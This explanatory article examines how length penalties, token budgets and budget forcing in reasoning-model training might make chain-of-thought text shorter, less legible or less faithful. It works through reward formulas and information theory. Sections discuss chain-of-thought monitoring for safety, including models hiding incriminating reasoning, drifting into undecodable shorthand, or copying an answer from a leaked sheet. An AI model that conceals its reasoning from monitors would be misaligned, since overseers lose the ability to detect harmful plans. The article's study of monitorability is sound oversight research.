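# Length penalties and token budgets: does paying for shorter reasoning make it unreadable?

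## What it means to put reasoning text under length pressure

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a language model that writes a long text before it answers and can draw on that text while answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or reasoning text. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the model typically uses it to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. Reasoning text improves answers on hard problems but takes time and money to produce, so developers put it under length pressure. Length pressure is any reward, penalty or limit that favors shorter reasoning.

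Length pressure might strip out padding and leave clear prose, or it might push the model towards a shorthand that outsiders can't follow. The second outcome would matter a good deal, because some researchers hope to supervise AI systems by reading the model's reasoning text.

### What length costs

Language models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 words in English, but different models divide the same text differently.

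Developers charge by the token, and they bill reasoning at the rate for output. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's cheaper Opus arrives weeks before its IPO*, a report for The Next Web, gives the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 as 20 dollars per million output tokens. At that price a trace (the reasoning text for one question) of 5,000 tokens costs

5,000 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.10 dollars,

or 10 cents, and a trace of 2,000 tokens costs 4 cents. A single user will hardly notice the 6 cents. A company that sends a million such questions saves 60,000 dollars. The sum changes with the model: at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the longer trace costs a quarter of a cent on the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 20 cents on Claude Fable 5.2.

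Reasoning can make up most of a model's output. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows 312 reasoning tokens in an output of 348. The record only illustrates the format and doesn't indicate an average, but it shows how the bill for a two-line answer can cover many more tokens than the answer itself contains.

Longer reasoning also takes more time, because the model writes its tokens one after another. Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. At that speed, 5,000 tokens take about 95 seconds and 2,000 take about 38. Research papers tend to report tokens rather than seconds. Zhu and Li (2025) explain in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, that this is because the time depends heavily on the hardware and software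 used.

Zhu and Li also give a reason for shortening reasoning that has little to do with price. Reasoning models write long, redundant chains even for trivial questions, a tendency researchers call overthinking, and very long chains do not consistently improve the answers.

Customers pay for all of the reasoning text but mostly cannot read it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and on many models it returns nothing unless the customer asks. Shorter reasoning therefore saves customers money, but they have no direct way to notice if the wording gets worse. The developer's staff and anyone else with access to the raw text would notice, either by reading it or through the automated monitors they run on it.

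### Training that checks the answer and leaves the wording free

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each of a set of questions with known answers. A program compares each answer with the known one, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) defines the objective as maximising the expected value of r(o, a), where o is the model's output, a is the reference answer and r is a rule-based function. The output o includes the reasoning, but if r checks only the final answer, the same answer gets the same reward whatever the reasoning looks like.

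In practice, developers add a few rules about form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the answer check in mathematics as "simple but brittle", since a model can solve the problem and still fail by formatting the answer differently. Developers therefore often reward the right format too. These rules need not restrict how the reasoning is written. One training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but sets no condition on how the reasoning should read. To collect solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, the same paper uses a different prompt, which asks for reasoning that a verifier can follow to the same answer.

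Models write more or less ordinary English even when the wording is free. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. The model therefore starts reinforcement learning with a strong habit of using words as people use them. The answer check neither maintains nor discourages this habit.

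Without length pressure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to make reasoning longer, as *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* notes. Length pressure counters this. In its simplest form, it is a term in the reward that falls as the token count rises. Like the answer check, a plain token count does not depend on the wording, so deleting a repetition reduces the penalty by the same amount as deleting a reasoning step of equal length.

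### Four ways to get shorter

The table gives four texts that lead to the right answer to a small problem: what do 3 pens at 4 dollars each and a pad at 5 dollars cost together? The token counts for the two prose versions follow OpenAI's rule of thumb. The shorthand count treats each number, letter and sign as one token.

| Version | Text | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Full prose | The question asks for the total cost. There are three pens, and each pen costs 4 dollars, so the pens cost 3 times 4, which is 12 dollars. The pad costs 5 dollars. Adding the pad to the pens gives 12 plus 5, which is 17 dollars. Let me check that: three pens at 4 dollars are 12, and 12 plus 5 is 17. So the total is 17 dollars. | 90 |
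| Concise prose | Three pens at 4 dollars cost 12 dollars. With the 5-dollar pad, the total is 17 dollars. | 23 |
| Shorthand | 3p@4=12, +5=17 | 11 |
| Answer only | 17 | 1 |

A program that checks whether the answer is 17 gives all four the same reward. With any length penalty, the last one earns the highest reward, provided the model can still get the answer right.

**Cutting repetition** accounts for most of the step from full to concise prose. The concise version drops the restated question and the second pass through the sum. A reader can still follow every step but no longer sees that the model checked its work. This loss is often small. Zhu and Li describe a measure called outcome efficiency, which is the share of its tokens that a model has used when it first reaches the correct answer. The measure is based on the observation that the first attempt is usually right and later attempts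 add little accuracy. Counted in words instead of tokens, the full version above first reaches 17 after 46 of its 70 words, about two thirds of the way through, and the concise version after 16 of its 17 words. The loss is larger when the first attempt was wrong and the check would have caught it.

**Shorthand** keeps the steps but writes them in a terser code. Here the reader loses the units and the names of things, and needs the question alongside to work out that "p" stands for pens and that the 5 is the pad. That takes only a moment when the signs are ordinary arithmetic. If the model had used symbols that gained their meaning only during its training, the reader might not be able to work them out at all, which is what people fear when they worry that length pressure makes reasoning unreadable. Shorthand may also save fewer tokens than its length on the page suggests. The shorthand line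 has about a sixth of the characters of the concise version but roughly half of its tokens, because a common word often takes only one token, and so does an odd sign.

**Silent steps** are steps that the model carries out inside the network while computing the next token, without writing them down. A capable model can surely multiply 3 by 4 this way. **Dropped steps** are steps that the model does not carry out at all, because it recalls the answer from a similar problem, copies it from the prompt, or guesses. In the pens example, both leave only the answer, 17, so the reader cannot tell which happened. Missing steps also make mistakes harder to trace. If the answer had been 27, a line reading "3@9=27" would show that the model had added the two prices and multiplied the sum by three. Given only 27, the reader has to work backwards and may reach the wrong explanation.

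A token count isn't enough to tell which of these four changes shortened a trace. If training takes the average trace from 5,000 tokens to 2,000, the compression ratio (length after divided by length before) is 0.4. Any of the four could produce that ratio, though a mixture is more likely. Someone has to read the text to identify repetition or shorthand. Reading isn't enough to tell silent steps from dropped ones, so a researcher also has to look at behaviour, for instance whether accuracy holds up on fresh problems where recall and guessing would fail.

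### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People often use "readable" to mean one of three things. Legibility is how easily a human or another model can follow the text. Faithfulness is how well the text reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour from the text, so it depends on which property the reader is looking for.

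Suppose the model copied 17 from an answer sheet accidentally left in the prompt, then wrote the concise version above. The text is legible but unfaithful, because the multiplication played no part in producing the answer. A monitor could check the arithmetic for errors, but it would find no sign of copying. If the model had instead written "sheet 17 ok use", the prose would be poor and a stranger might have to read it twice, but it would show that the answer was copied.

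Reasoning can become hard to read, or it can stop informing an overseer, and these failures call for different evidence. Showing that reasoning stays fluent after training doesn't establish that an overseer still learns anything from it. A monitor may also miss nothing when the wording is strange, so reports of strange wording aren't enough evidence that monitoring has failed.

### A fragile chance for oversight

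In a position paper, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups explain why reasoning text matters for safety. Their argument starts from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer computes a single token, information passes through its layers in only one direction. To feed a late result back into an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If the model needs the text for hard tasks and people can read it, an automated monitor has a fair chance of catching a model that plans something harmful.

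The paper distinguishes this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so. On easy tasks a model may write out its reasoning from habit, and training can remove a habit. The paper also cautions that necessity doesn't guarantee that a reader can see all of the model's reasoning. The text must hold some information that the model uses, but the tokens could in principle carry meanings that no reader can decode, or the visible steps could look harmless while the incriminating ones stay inside the network.

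They call the opportunity fragile because it may depend on how developers train models today. They say heavy training on outcomes alone "might no longer incentivise legibility", and cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from readable English. They also say that shaping the reasoning directly, including to make it shorter, might leave it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. They mention a length penalty only once, saying it might cause a model to "shortcut important reasoning steps".

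So their worry about length is mainly that steps will go missing. They link the fear of an undecodable language to outcome-based training in general. The two worries are easy to confuse in discussion. The paper offers no experiment of its own on either, so its recommendations are mild: developers should measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding how to train and what to release. The paper also allows that some direct shaping of reasoning could make models safer, and that this might justify a small loss of monitorability.

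Their distinction suggests that shorthand is most likely to appear on problems the network can't solve without writing. A model under length pressure can answer the pens problem with no written reasoning, but skipping it on these harder problems produces wrong answers, which earn no reward. Once the model has cut the repetition, it can look for a solution with fewer steps. If it finds none, it can get shorter only by compressing the wording, though it is uncertain how much length this can save. Korbak and colleagues also point out that models that can do more reasoning internally will need the text for fewer tasks.

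## The methods: rewards and budgets that shorten reasoning

The reward formula developers choose determines whether a model gets the most reward by dropping a step, compressing its wording or leaving the text alone. In the main formulas, compared below, r is the reward for one answer, c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote.

### From a reward to a changed model

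Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, name group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the main algorithm for training reasoning models. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a program computes a reward for each. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

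Finally, it adjusts the network to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer with a reward of 0.2 therefore becomes more likely if its group averages 0 and less likely if its group averages 0.5.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use an algorithm closely related to GRPO that gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It doesn't identify which words made the answer right or short, so if a short, correct answer contains an odd abbreviation, training makes the abbreviation more likely along with the rest of the answer.

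Suppose a model writes four answers to one problem. A is correct and takes 400 tokens, B is correct and takes 900, C is wrong and takes 200, and D is correct and takes 1,600. If the reward ignores length, they receive 1, 1, 0 and 1. The average is 0.75, so training reinforces A, B and D equally and makes C less likely.

### Penalties on length

The simplest design is a fixed penalty, correctness minus a price per token:

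r = c − λn

At λ = 0.0005, answer A earns 1 − 0.0005 × 400 = 0.8. The penalty for 2,000 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one. A correct answer of 2,400 tokens earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while the wrong answer C, with 200 tokens, earns −0.1. If a hard problem can't be solved in fewer than 2,400 tokens, training favours the short wrong answer. Lee and colleagues tested a version that avoids this problem. It sets r = c − 0.3n/L, where L is the maximum length, so the penalty never exceeds 0.3.

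The formula also determines how much accuracy is worth giving up to save a token. A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − λn, so cutting k tokens raises the expected reward as long as it lowers p by less than λk. At λ = 0.0005, a 20-token step is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point, and a 200-token second pass must correct more than one answer in ten. Many genuine checks would fall below that threshold because they catch mistakes only occasionally.

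Arora and Zanette penalise correct answers only, and they measure length against the other correct answers to the same problem:

r = c × (1 − α × σ((n − m) / s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength α lies between 0 and 1, and the experiments used values from 0.05 to 0.4. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, and a correct one always scores more than 1 − α, so even a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one. With α = 0.2, the four answers score about 0.95, 0.91, 0 and 0.84. Because lengths are compared only within one problem, a hard problem whose correct answers all run to thousands of tokens brings no extra penalty.

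They also prove that, under idealised conditions, this penalty does not reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can put any probability on any response, and that each problem has at least one correct response. Every correct response then gets a higher reward than every wrong one, so the best possible model always answers correctly. But that model would also choose the shortest correct response, which could be the bare answer with no reasoning if the checker looks only at the final answer. A real model often needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer. The proof doesn't account for this, so it gives little guidance on how far a real model can shorten its reasoning.

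### Limits and targets

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, keep the ordinary correctness reward and cut the text. They discard everything after the first L tokens, reasoning and answer together, before a program checks the answer:

r = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

Hou and colleagues gave no reward for a correct answer that came after a token limit, which was stated in the prompt. They trained the model using GRPO, with 16 answers per problem. A limit far below the model's usual length would leave almost no answers to reward, so they also tried lowering it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The limit applied only during training. In later tests the models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and on hard problems they often went well past the training limit.

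A hard cut-off treats an answer that is one token too long the same as one that is thousands too long. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares it with a softer design that adds a second threshold below the cut-off. Above that threshold, a penalty grows gradually with length, so the reward starts to fall before the answer reaches the cut-off.

With L1, a model trained by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, the user picks the length. Each training prompt ends with the instruction "Think for T tokens", where T is a random number between 100 and 4,000. The reward falls with the distance from that target in either direction:

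r = c − α × |T − n|

They set α to 0.0003, which makes a miss of 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. After 700 training steps with this reward, which they call Exact, they trained the model for another 120 steps with a variant called Max:

r = c × (α × (T − n) + 0.5), with the bracket held between 0 and 1

Max treats T as an upper limit. A correct answer exactly on target scores 0.5, a shorter one scores more, and one that overshoots by about 1,670 tokens scores zero. The two rewards can therefore rank a short answer differently. With a target of 800 tokens, Exact scores B above A (0.97 to 0.88), while Max scores A above B (0.62 to 0.47).

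L1 learned to match the token count requested in the prompt, missing by about 3 per cent on average on mathematics problems and by 20 to 40 per cent in other subjects. The method does not always transfer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo3-7B, an open model trained with the Exact reward, wrote between 1,200 and 1,450 tokens per mathematics problem whether the prompt specified 512 or 3,000.

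At least one commercial developer has adopted L1's rewards. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with the Exact reward for about 300 steps and then with the Max reward for about 100. It drew the budget from five fixed values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

### Comparing answers with each other

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, published the length reward for a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It needs no target. The shortest and longest answers in the group, with lengths n_min and n_max, set the scale. In the notation of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a correct answer earns

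r = 1 + β × (0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min))

The length term ranges from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. If all the answers have the same length, it is zero. A wrong answer starts from 0 and receives the length term only when that term is negative, so wrong answers can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. Kimi Team begins training without the length term and adds it later.

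### Four rewards for the same answers

The table gives the rewards of the four answers under four of these designs. The target column uses L1's Exact reward.

| Answer | Fixed penalty, λ = 0.0005 | Cut-off at 1,000 tokens | Target of 800 tokens, α = 0.0003 | Group-relative, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 400 tokens | 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| B: correct, 900 tokens | 0.55 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
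| C: wrong, 200 tokens | −0.10 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| D: correct, 1,600 tokens | 0.20 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Among correct answers, the fixed penalty always gives shorter ones a higher reward. Answer D is correct, but its reward is below the group's average of 0.36, so training makes D less likely, along with whatever it did with its extra 1,200 tokens. This is desirable if D solved the problem in 400 tokens and the rest was repetition, but harmful if D used the only method that also works on harder problems.

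The cut-off gives A and B the same reward, so it trains a model to finish in time but not to shorten a 900-token answer to 400 tokens. It also gives D, a correct answer that came too late, the same reward as C, a wrong answer.

With a target of 800 tokens, B earns the highest reward. A would earn more if it were longer, so training may lengthen short answers. All three correct answers still score above average, so the model learns mainly to be correct and, more weakly, to get close to the target length in the prompt. If the target were 400, A would earn the full 1 and B only 0.85.

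The group-relative reward ranks the answers in the same order as the fixed penalty but keeps the correct ones close together. D's reward stays above average, so D becomes more likely, though by less than A. With β at 0.2, a correct answer always gets at least 0.9, so even the 2,400-token answer that scored below C under the fixed penalty would score well above it here. An answer's reward also depends on the other answers in its group. Without C, A would be the shortest and would get 1.10 instead of 1.07.

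### Pressure on answers that are already short

Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a fixed limit penalises only the answers that exceed it, while a fixed penalty on length also applies to answers well within any sensible budget. This difference matters for readability because only some designs still reward cutting steps or shortening the wording once the repetition is gone.

A cut-off stops rewarding shorter answers once the model's answers already fit within it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had to lower the limit for Qwen3-8B from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 to apply any pressure, because the model's average on the training problems was already below 4,000. Even with a cut-off, choosing which version of a model to keep can add some pressure towards shorter answers. Hou and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training, excluded those that had lost more than a tenth of their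 accuracy, and picked the one with the shortest answers.

The fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every token, however long the answer is. Cutting an answer from 50 tokens to 40 raises the reward by only 0.005, compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

In Kimi Team's reward, the penalty per token depends on the range of lengths in the group instead of being fixed. If all the answers are correct, the shortest gets 0.2 more than the longest, whether the lengths range from 400 to 5,000 tokens or from 40 to 50. In the second case, each saved token adds 0.02 to the reward, compared with 0.00014 in the four-answer example. The pressure to cut each token therefore grows as the answers become closer in length, which is also when there is least repetition left to cut. Arora and Zanette's penalty behaves similarly because it divides by the standard deviation of the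 lengths.

### How a small penalty becomes a large one

GRPO's own division by the standard deviation can have the same effect. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards accounts for most of the standard deviation and the length term matters little, but when all the answers are correct, only length distinguishes their rewards.

If C is removed from the four-answer group, the group-relative rewards for A, B and D are 1.10, 1.02 and 0.90. After the division, their advantages are about 1.15, 0.14 and −1.29. Training made D more likely when C was in the group, where D's advantage was 0.36, but now it pushes D down about three quarters as hard as it pushed down C, the wrong answer. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change these advantages, because the rewards would move ten times closer together and the division would spread them out again.

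Arora and Zanette derive the same result for their own penalty. If all answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever α is, so they left the division out. When they put it back as a test, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

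Lee and colleagues extend the argument to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong and the penalty applies to wrong answers too, the shortest one gets the highest advantage. With only two answers, the paper's formula always gives advantages of +1 and −1, whether the answers differ by ten tokens or by two thousand. As the lengths converge, the advantage per token of difference grows, but the advantage itself stays at 1, although the paper describes it as growing without limit. Either way, training strongly pushes the model toward short wrong answers.

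Their experiment supports this explanation only weakly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a bonus for short correct answers and a separate length term for wrong ones. In all three runs with the length term for wrong answers, including one where it was thirty times weaker than the bonus, the model collapsed, with its reasoning becoming very short and its accuracy falling by more than 20 points. Of the two runs without that term, one also collapsed and the other stayed stable. The formula they give for these runs also rewards wrong answers for being longer, whereas their derivation penalizes them for it.

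Two of the designs above also attach a length term to wrong answers, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with each of them under GRPO. L1's Exact reward pulls the length of wrong answers towards the target rather than zero, but one model, Olmo3-7B, still did badly. With a target of 3,000 tokens, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92 per cent before training to 67 per cent, and its reasoning shrank from about 5,050 tokens to 1,420. The two Qwen models both scored 87 per cent with the same target, losing two and five points. The experiment does not show whether the length term on wrong answers caused Olmo's fall. Kimi Team's reward penalises wrong answers that are longer than the midpoint of the group, yet all three models trained with it kept their accuracy on the same problems to within two points. However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose which version of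 each model to keep by its score on a validation set, which could hide a later collapse.

### Budgets that follow difficulty

A single length penalty or token budget is too loose for easy problems and too tight for hard ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a reward that encourages concise answers to simple questions and prioritizes accuracy over brevity on difficult ones. Arora and Zanette get some of this effect by comparing responses to the same problem.

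Zhu and Li's survey describes other methods that adjust the pressure for shorter reasoning during training. Short-RL switches off its length penalty when accuracy in a batch drops. Light-R1 caps the bonus for short correct answers so that length does not collapse early in training. Su and Cardie's method changes the weight of the length penalty according to how often the model is right.

Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that any fixed penalty is hard to tune because the model's abilities change while it trains. They treat the desired length as a constraint, and the algorithm raises the penalty's weight while answers are too long and lowers it once they are short enough.

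ACOER, which Lee and colleagues propose after their collapse experiments, combines several of these ideas. Length affects the reward only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns a bonus that depends on its length relative to a budget, which is a moving average of the lengths of the model's recent correct answers. An answer at half the budget gets about 70 per cent of the full bonus, and one that uses the whole budget gets none. The budget shrinks as the model's correct answers get shorter, so a length that once earned a bonus eventually stops earning one. A controller reduces the bonus when accuracy falls.

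These controllers all respond to accuracy or length. They may well keep a model from dropping steps it needs to get the right answer, but none of them would react if the text stayed correct and became harder to read.

### Stopping the text at use

Developers can also limit reasoning without any training for length. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, budget forcing, in *s1*. They first fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning so that it would reason at length. A program then controls the length as the model writes. When the reasoning reaches the maximum, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks that marker when the model would otherwise stop and appends "Wait".

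In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. When "Wait" is added to its reasoning, it rereads the word, counts 3 and corrects itself. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end-of-reasoning marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the follow-up models, s1.1, which use the same control but were trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Google's Gemini.

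Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with asking for a length in the prompt. Their prompts stated a maximum number of tokens or steps, or asked the model to think for a short or long time. Budget forcing always kept within the limit because it does not depend on the model following instructions.

The drawback of cutting reasoning off at a token limit is that the model doesn't plan for the limit. Hou and colleagues show a model with a 2,000-token budget that spent 453 tokens restating and understanding the problem, and was cut off before it could find its mistake. After training with ThinkPrune, the model spent 166 tokens on that part and solved the problem. Aggarwal and Welleck say that cutting the text mid-step hurts accuracy and makes the reasoning harder for users to interpret.

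Budget forcing leaves the reader with ordinary prose that breaks off. The model can't develop a shorthand in response, however often the program cuts it short, because that takes training and budget forcing doesn't change the network's weights.

### What a token count leaves out

Like the plain token count, all of these rewards measure length without regard to wording. Under the fixed penalty with λ = 0.0005, deleting the word "the" twenty times raises the reward by 0.01, the same as deleting one 20-token reasoning step. Under the cut-off, neither change raises the reward until the answer fits within the limit, and then the reward is 1, whichever tokens the model removed. L1's Exact reward can even rise when the model adds words, and it rises as much for filler as for a useful check of the same length.

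Only the answer check counteracts the pressure to shorten reasoning. Leaving out an article such as "the" will rarely change the answer, so the check does little to preserve ordinary grammar. It preserves a step only to the extent that the model needs to write that step out to get the answer right, so it also does little to preserve steps that mainly help the reader.

Methods that shorten reasoning without a length reward also rely on the token count. *Correct, Concise and Complete* tests one in which the model writes eight answers to each problem and then trains on the shortest correct one. Arora and Zanette tried this too, along with training on pairs that mark the shortest correct answer as better than the longest. If the shortest correct answer is short because its wording is clipped, the model learns the clipped wording.

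Some developers also train models to use language consistently. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the Korean company LG trained its EXAONE 4.0 models to prefer answers that are correct, brief and consistent in language. This presumably means that the text stays in one language, which would rule out some odd wording but still allow abbreviations and missing words.

A reward can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. A model that starts with fluent English will shorten its answers much more often by skipping a repetition than by using a private symbol, so training will tend to cut repetition first. How much the model could then save by changing its wording depends on how much ordinary prose can be compressed.

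## Theory: what information theory predicts about a shortened code

Written English is far longer than its content requires, and information theory, the mathematics of encoding messages, measures the excess. That measurement supports an argument that a model under pressure to shorten its reasoning will end up writing shorthand. The argument works for a sender who has to get a message to someone who doesn't know it. Reasoning text differs because a model writes it for its own use and could in principle derive all of it from the question.

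### Entropy and the slack in English

Suppose a source produces symbols with known probabilities. A symbol of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so one that turns up half the time carries 1 bit and one that turns up an eighth of the time carries 3. Entropy is the average over all the symbols:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Claude Shannon proved in his 1948 source coding theorem that no code can store a long run of such symbols in fewer than H bits per symbol without almost certainly losing information, and that some codes come as close to H as one likes. The best codes give short codewords to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols.

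A text's redundancy is the share of its capacity that it leaves unused. Twenty-six letters and a space could carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character if a writer used them all equally often and in random order. *LLMZip* (2023), a paper on compressing text with language models, cites an estimate by Cover and King that English carries no more than about 1.3 bits per character, which makes it at least about 73 per cent redundant.

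Redundancy helps protect readers against errors. In the Spanish phrase "los árboles verdes" (the green trees), all three words mark the plural, so a reader who misses one ending still knows that there is more than one tree. In a perfectly compressed text, every string of symbols is a valid message, so one wrong symbol produces a different message instead of a visible mistake.

Redundancy also lets outsiders break codes. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, and identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Each character of English has about 3.5 bits of redundancy, which a codebreaker can use to test guesses, so after about 25 characters only one key is likely to give sensible English. Without redundancy, every key gives a sensible message, and more text doesn't help. Outsiders with enough text could therefore work out a shorthand that keeps some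 of the patterns of English, but to break a code with no redundancy they would need other clues, such as the question and the answer.

### A short code needs a shared codebook

Suppose a model's reasoning consists of four types of step. The table gives their probabilities and two codebooks, one built for those probabilities and one for a reader who assumes all four are equally likely.

| Step | Probability | Codeword fitted to the probabilities | Codeword for equal probabilities |
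|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
| Substitute | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| Compare | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| Backtrack | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |
| Average length | | 1.75 bits | 2 bits |

The entropy of these steps is 1.75 bits, so no codebook can be shorter on average than the first. But the shorter code helps only readers who have that codebook. It encodes the sequence calculate, substitute, calculate, compare as 0100110. A reader with the second codebook would split that into 01, 00, 11 and a leftover 0, and read substitute, calculate, backtrack.

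If the steps occur with probabilities p and the code fits the probabilities q that the reader expects, the expected length is

H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the reader's expectations match the writer's habits and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.25 bits, and adding it to 1.75 gives 2 bits. A reader whose expectations are reversed, with half the probability on backtracking, a quarter on comparing and an eighth on each of the others, would need a code that averages 2.625 bits.

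The divergence is the extra length needed to write for that reader, and a writer who switches to a private code saves exactly that much. The further a model's habits drift from what people expect, the more length it can save. The rewards described above increase with this saving but don't account for what the reader loses.

### The price is per token

Length penalties count tokens, and a token can carry very different amounts of information. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the most that one token can carry is log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) applies the same ceiling to a whole chain of thought C of L tokens:

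I(Y; C | X) ≤ L × log₂ V

The left side is the information the chain adds about the answer Y for someone who already has the question X, and V is the vocabulary size.

Ordinary English carries far less information per token than the ceiling allows. At OpenAI's figure of 75 words per 100 tokens, and a little under six characters per word including the space, a token covers about 4.3 characters, or about 5.6 bits at 1.3 bits per character. A perfect code could therefore carry the same content in about a third of the tokens. Reasoning text is probably even more redundant in places. In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) found stretches of ordinary traces in which each token carried only about 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), given the question and the text before it.

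To get near 17.6 bits per token, a writer would have to use all 200,000 tokens about equally often. English mostly uses a small part of the vocabulary, so a compressed text would contain more rare words, symbols, fragments of code and characters from other scripts. A phrase like "let me check whether this is right" takes about seven tokens, and replacing it with a single rarely used symbol would save six each time. Replacing the phrases a model writes most often would save the most. If a tokenizer packs more meaning into each token of one language than of another, a penalty per token also favours the denser language. Familiar abbreviations save much less, as in the shorthand for the pens problem.

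If this argument is right, reasoning text under enough length pressure should fill up with rare tokens, mixed languages and symbols whose meaning depends on a codebook that only the model has.

### The question already fixes the answer

Shannon's theorem applies to a receiver who lacks the message. If a model always picks its most probable next token, the question determines the trace, and a receiver with the question and a copy of the model can regenerate the trace without being sent any of it. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) of the trace Z given the question X is therefore zero, and the theorem sets no minimum length for a source with zero entropy.

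Models usually sample with some randomness, which makes the entropy of the trace positive, but this randomness only determines which wording or route the model takes. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, the question fixes that answer, so no trace can add information about it in Shannon's sense, although the upper limit of L × log₂ V still holds.

The computation a problem requires sets a minimum length for the trace. The product of two 20-digit numbers follows entirely from the numbers, but a network that can't find it in one pass has to write down partial results, a necessity Korbak and colleagues described. Each token gives the network one more pass, whether it is a rare symbol that carries 17 bits or the word "the". Packing three steps into one symbol therefore shortens the trace only if the network can carry out all three in the passes that remain. Even a predictable phrase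 may help, since the network computes something while writing it.

This weakens the argument for shorthand but doesn't refute it. If a model's prose takes more passes than the problem requires, the model could still save tokens by rewording. Finding the minimum number of passes requires experiments, because information theory doesn't determine it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure goes wrong here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with one who can only use predictors from some set 𝒱. Each predictor f takes the evidence x and gives a probability to each possible outcome y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set achieves:

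H_𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of log(1 / f[x](y))

The usable information in X about Y is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | nothing) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

This measure equals Shannon's when the predictors are unrestricted, but can differ from it when they are restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages encrypted with a public key that everyone knows. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but a person reading the encrypted text learns almost nothing. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though processing data cannot add information in Shannon's sense, a theorem known as the data processing inequality.

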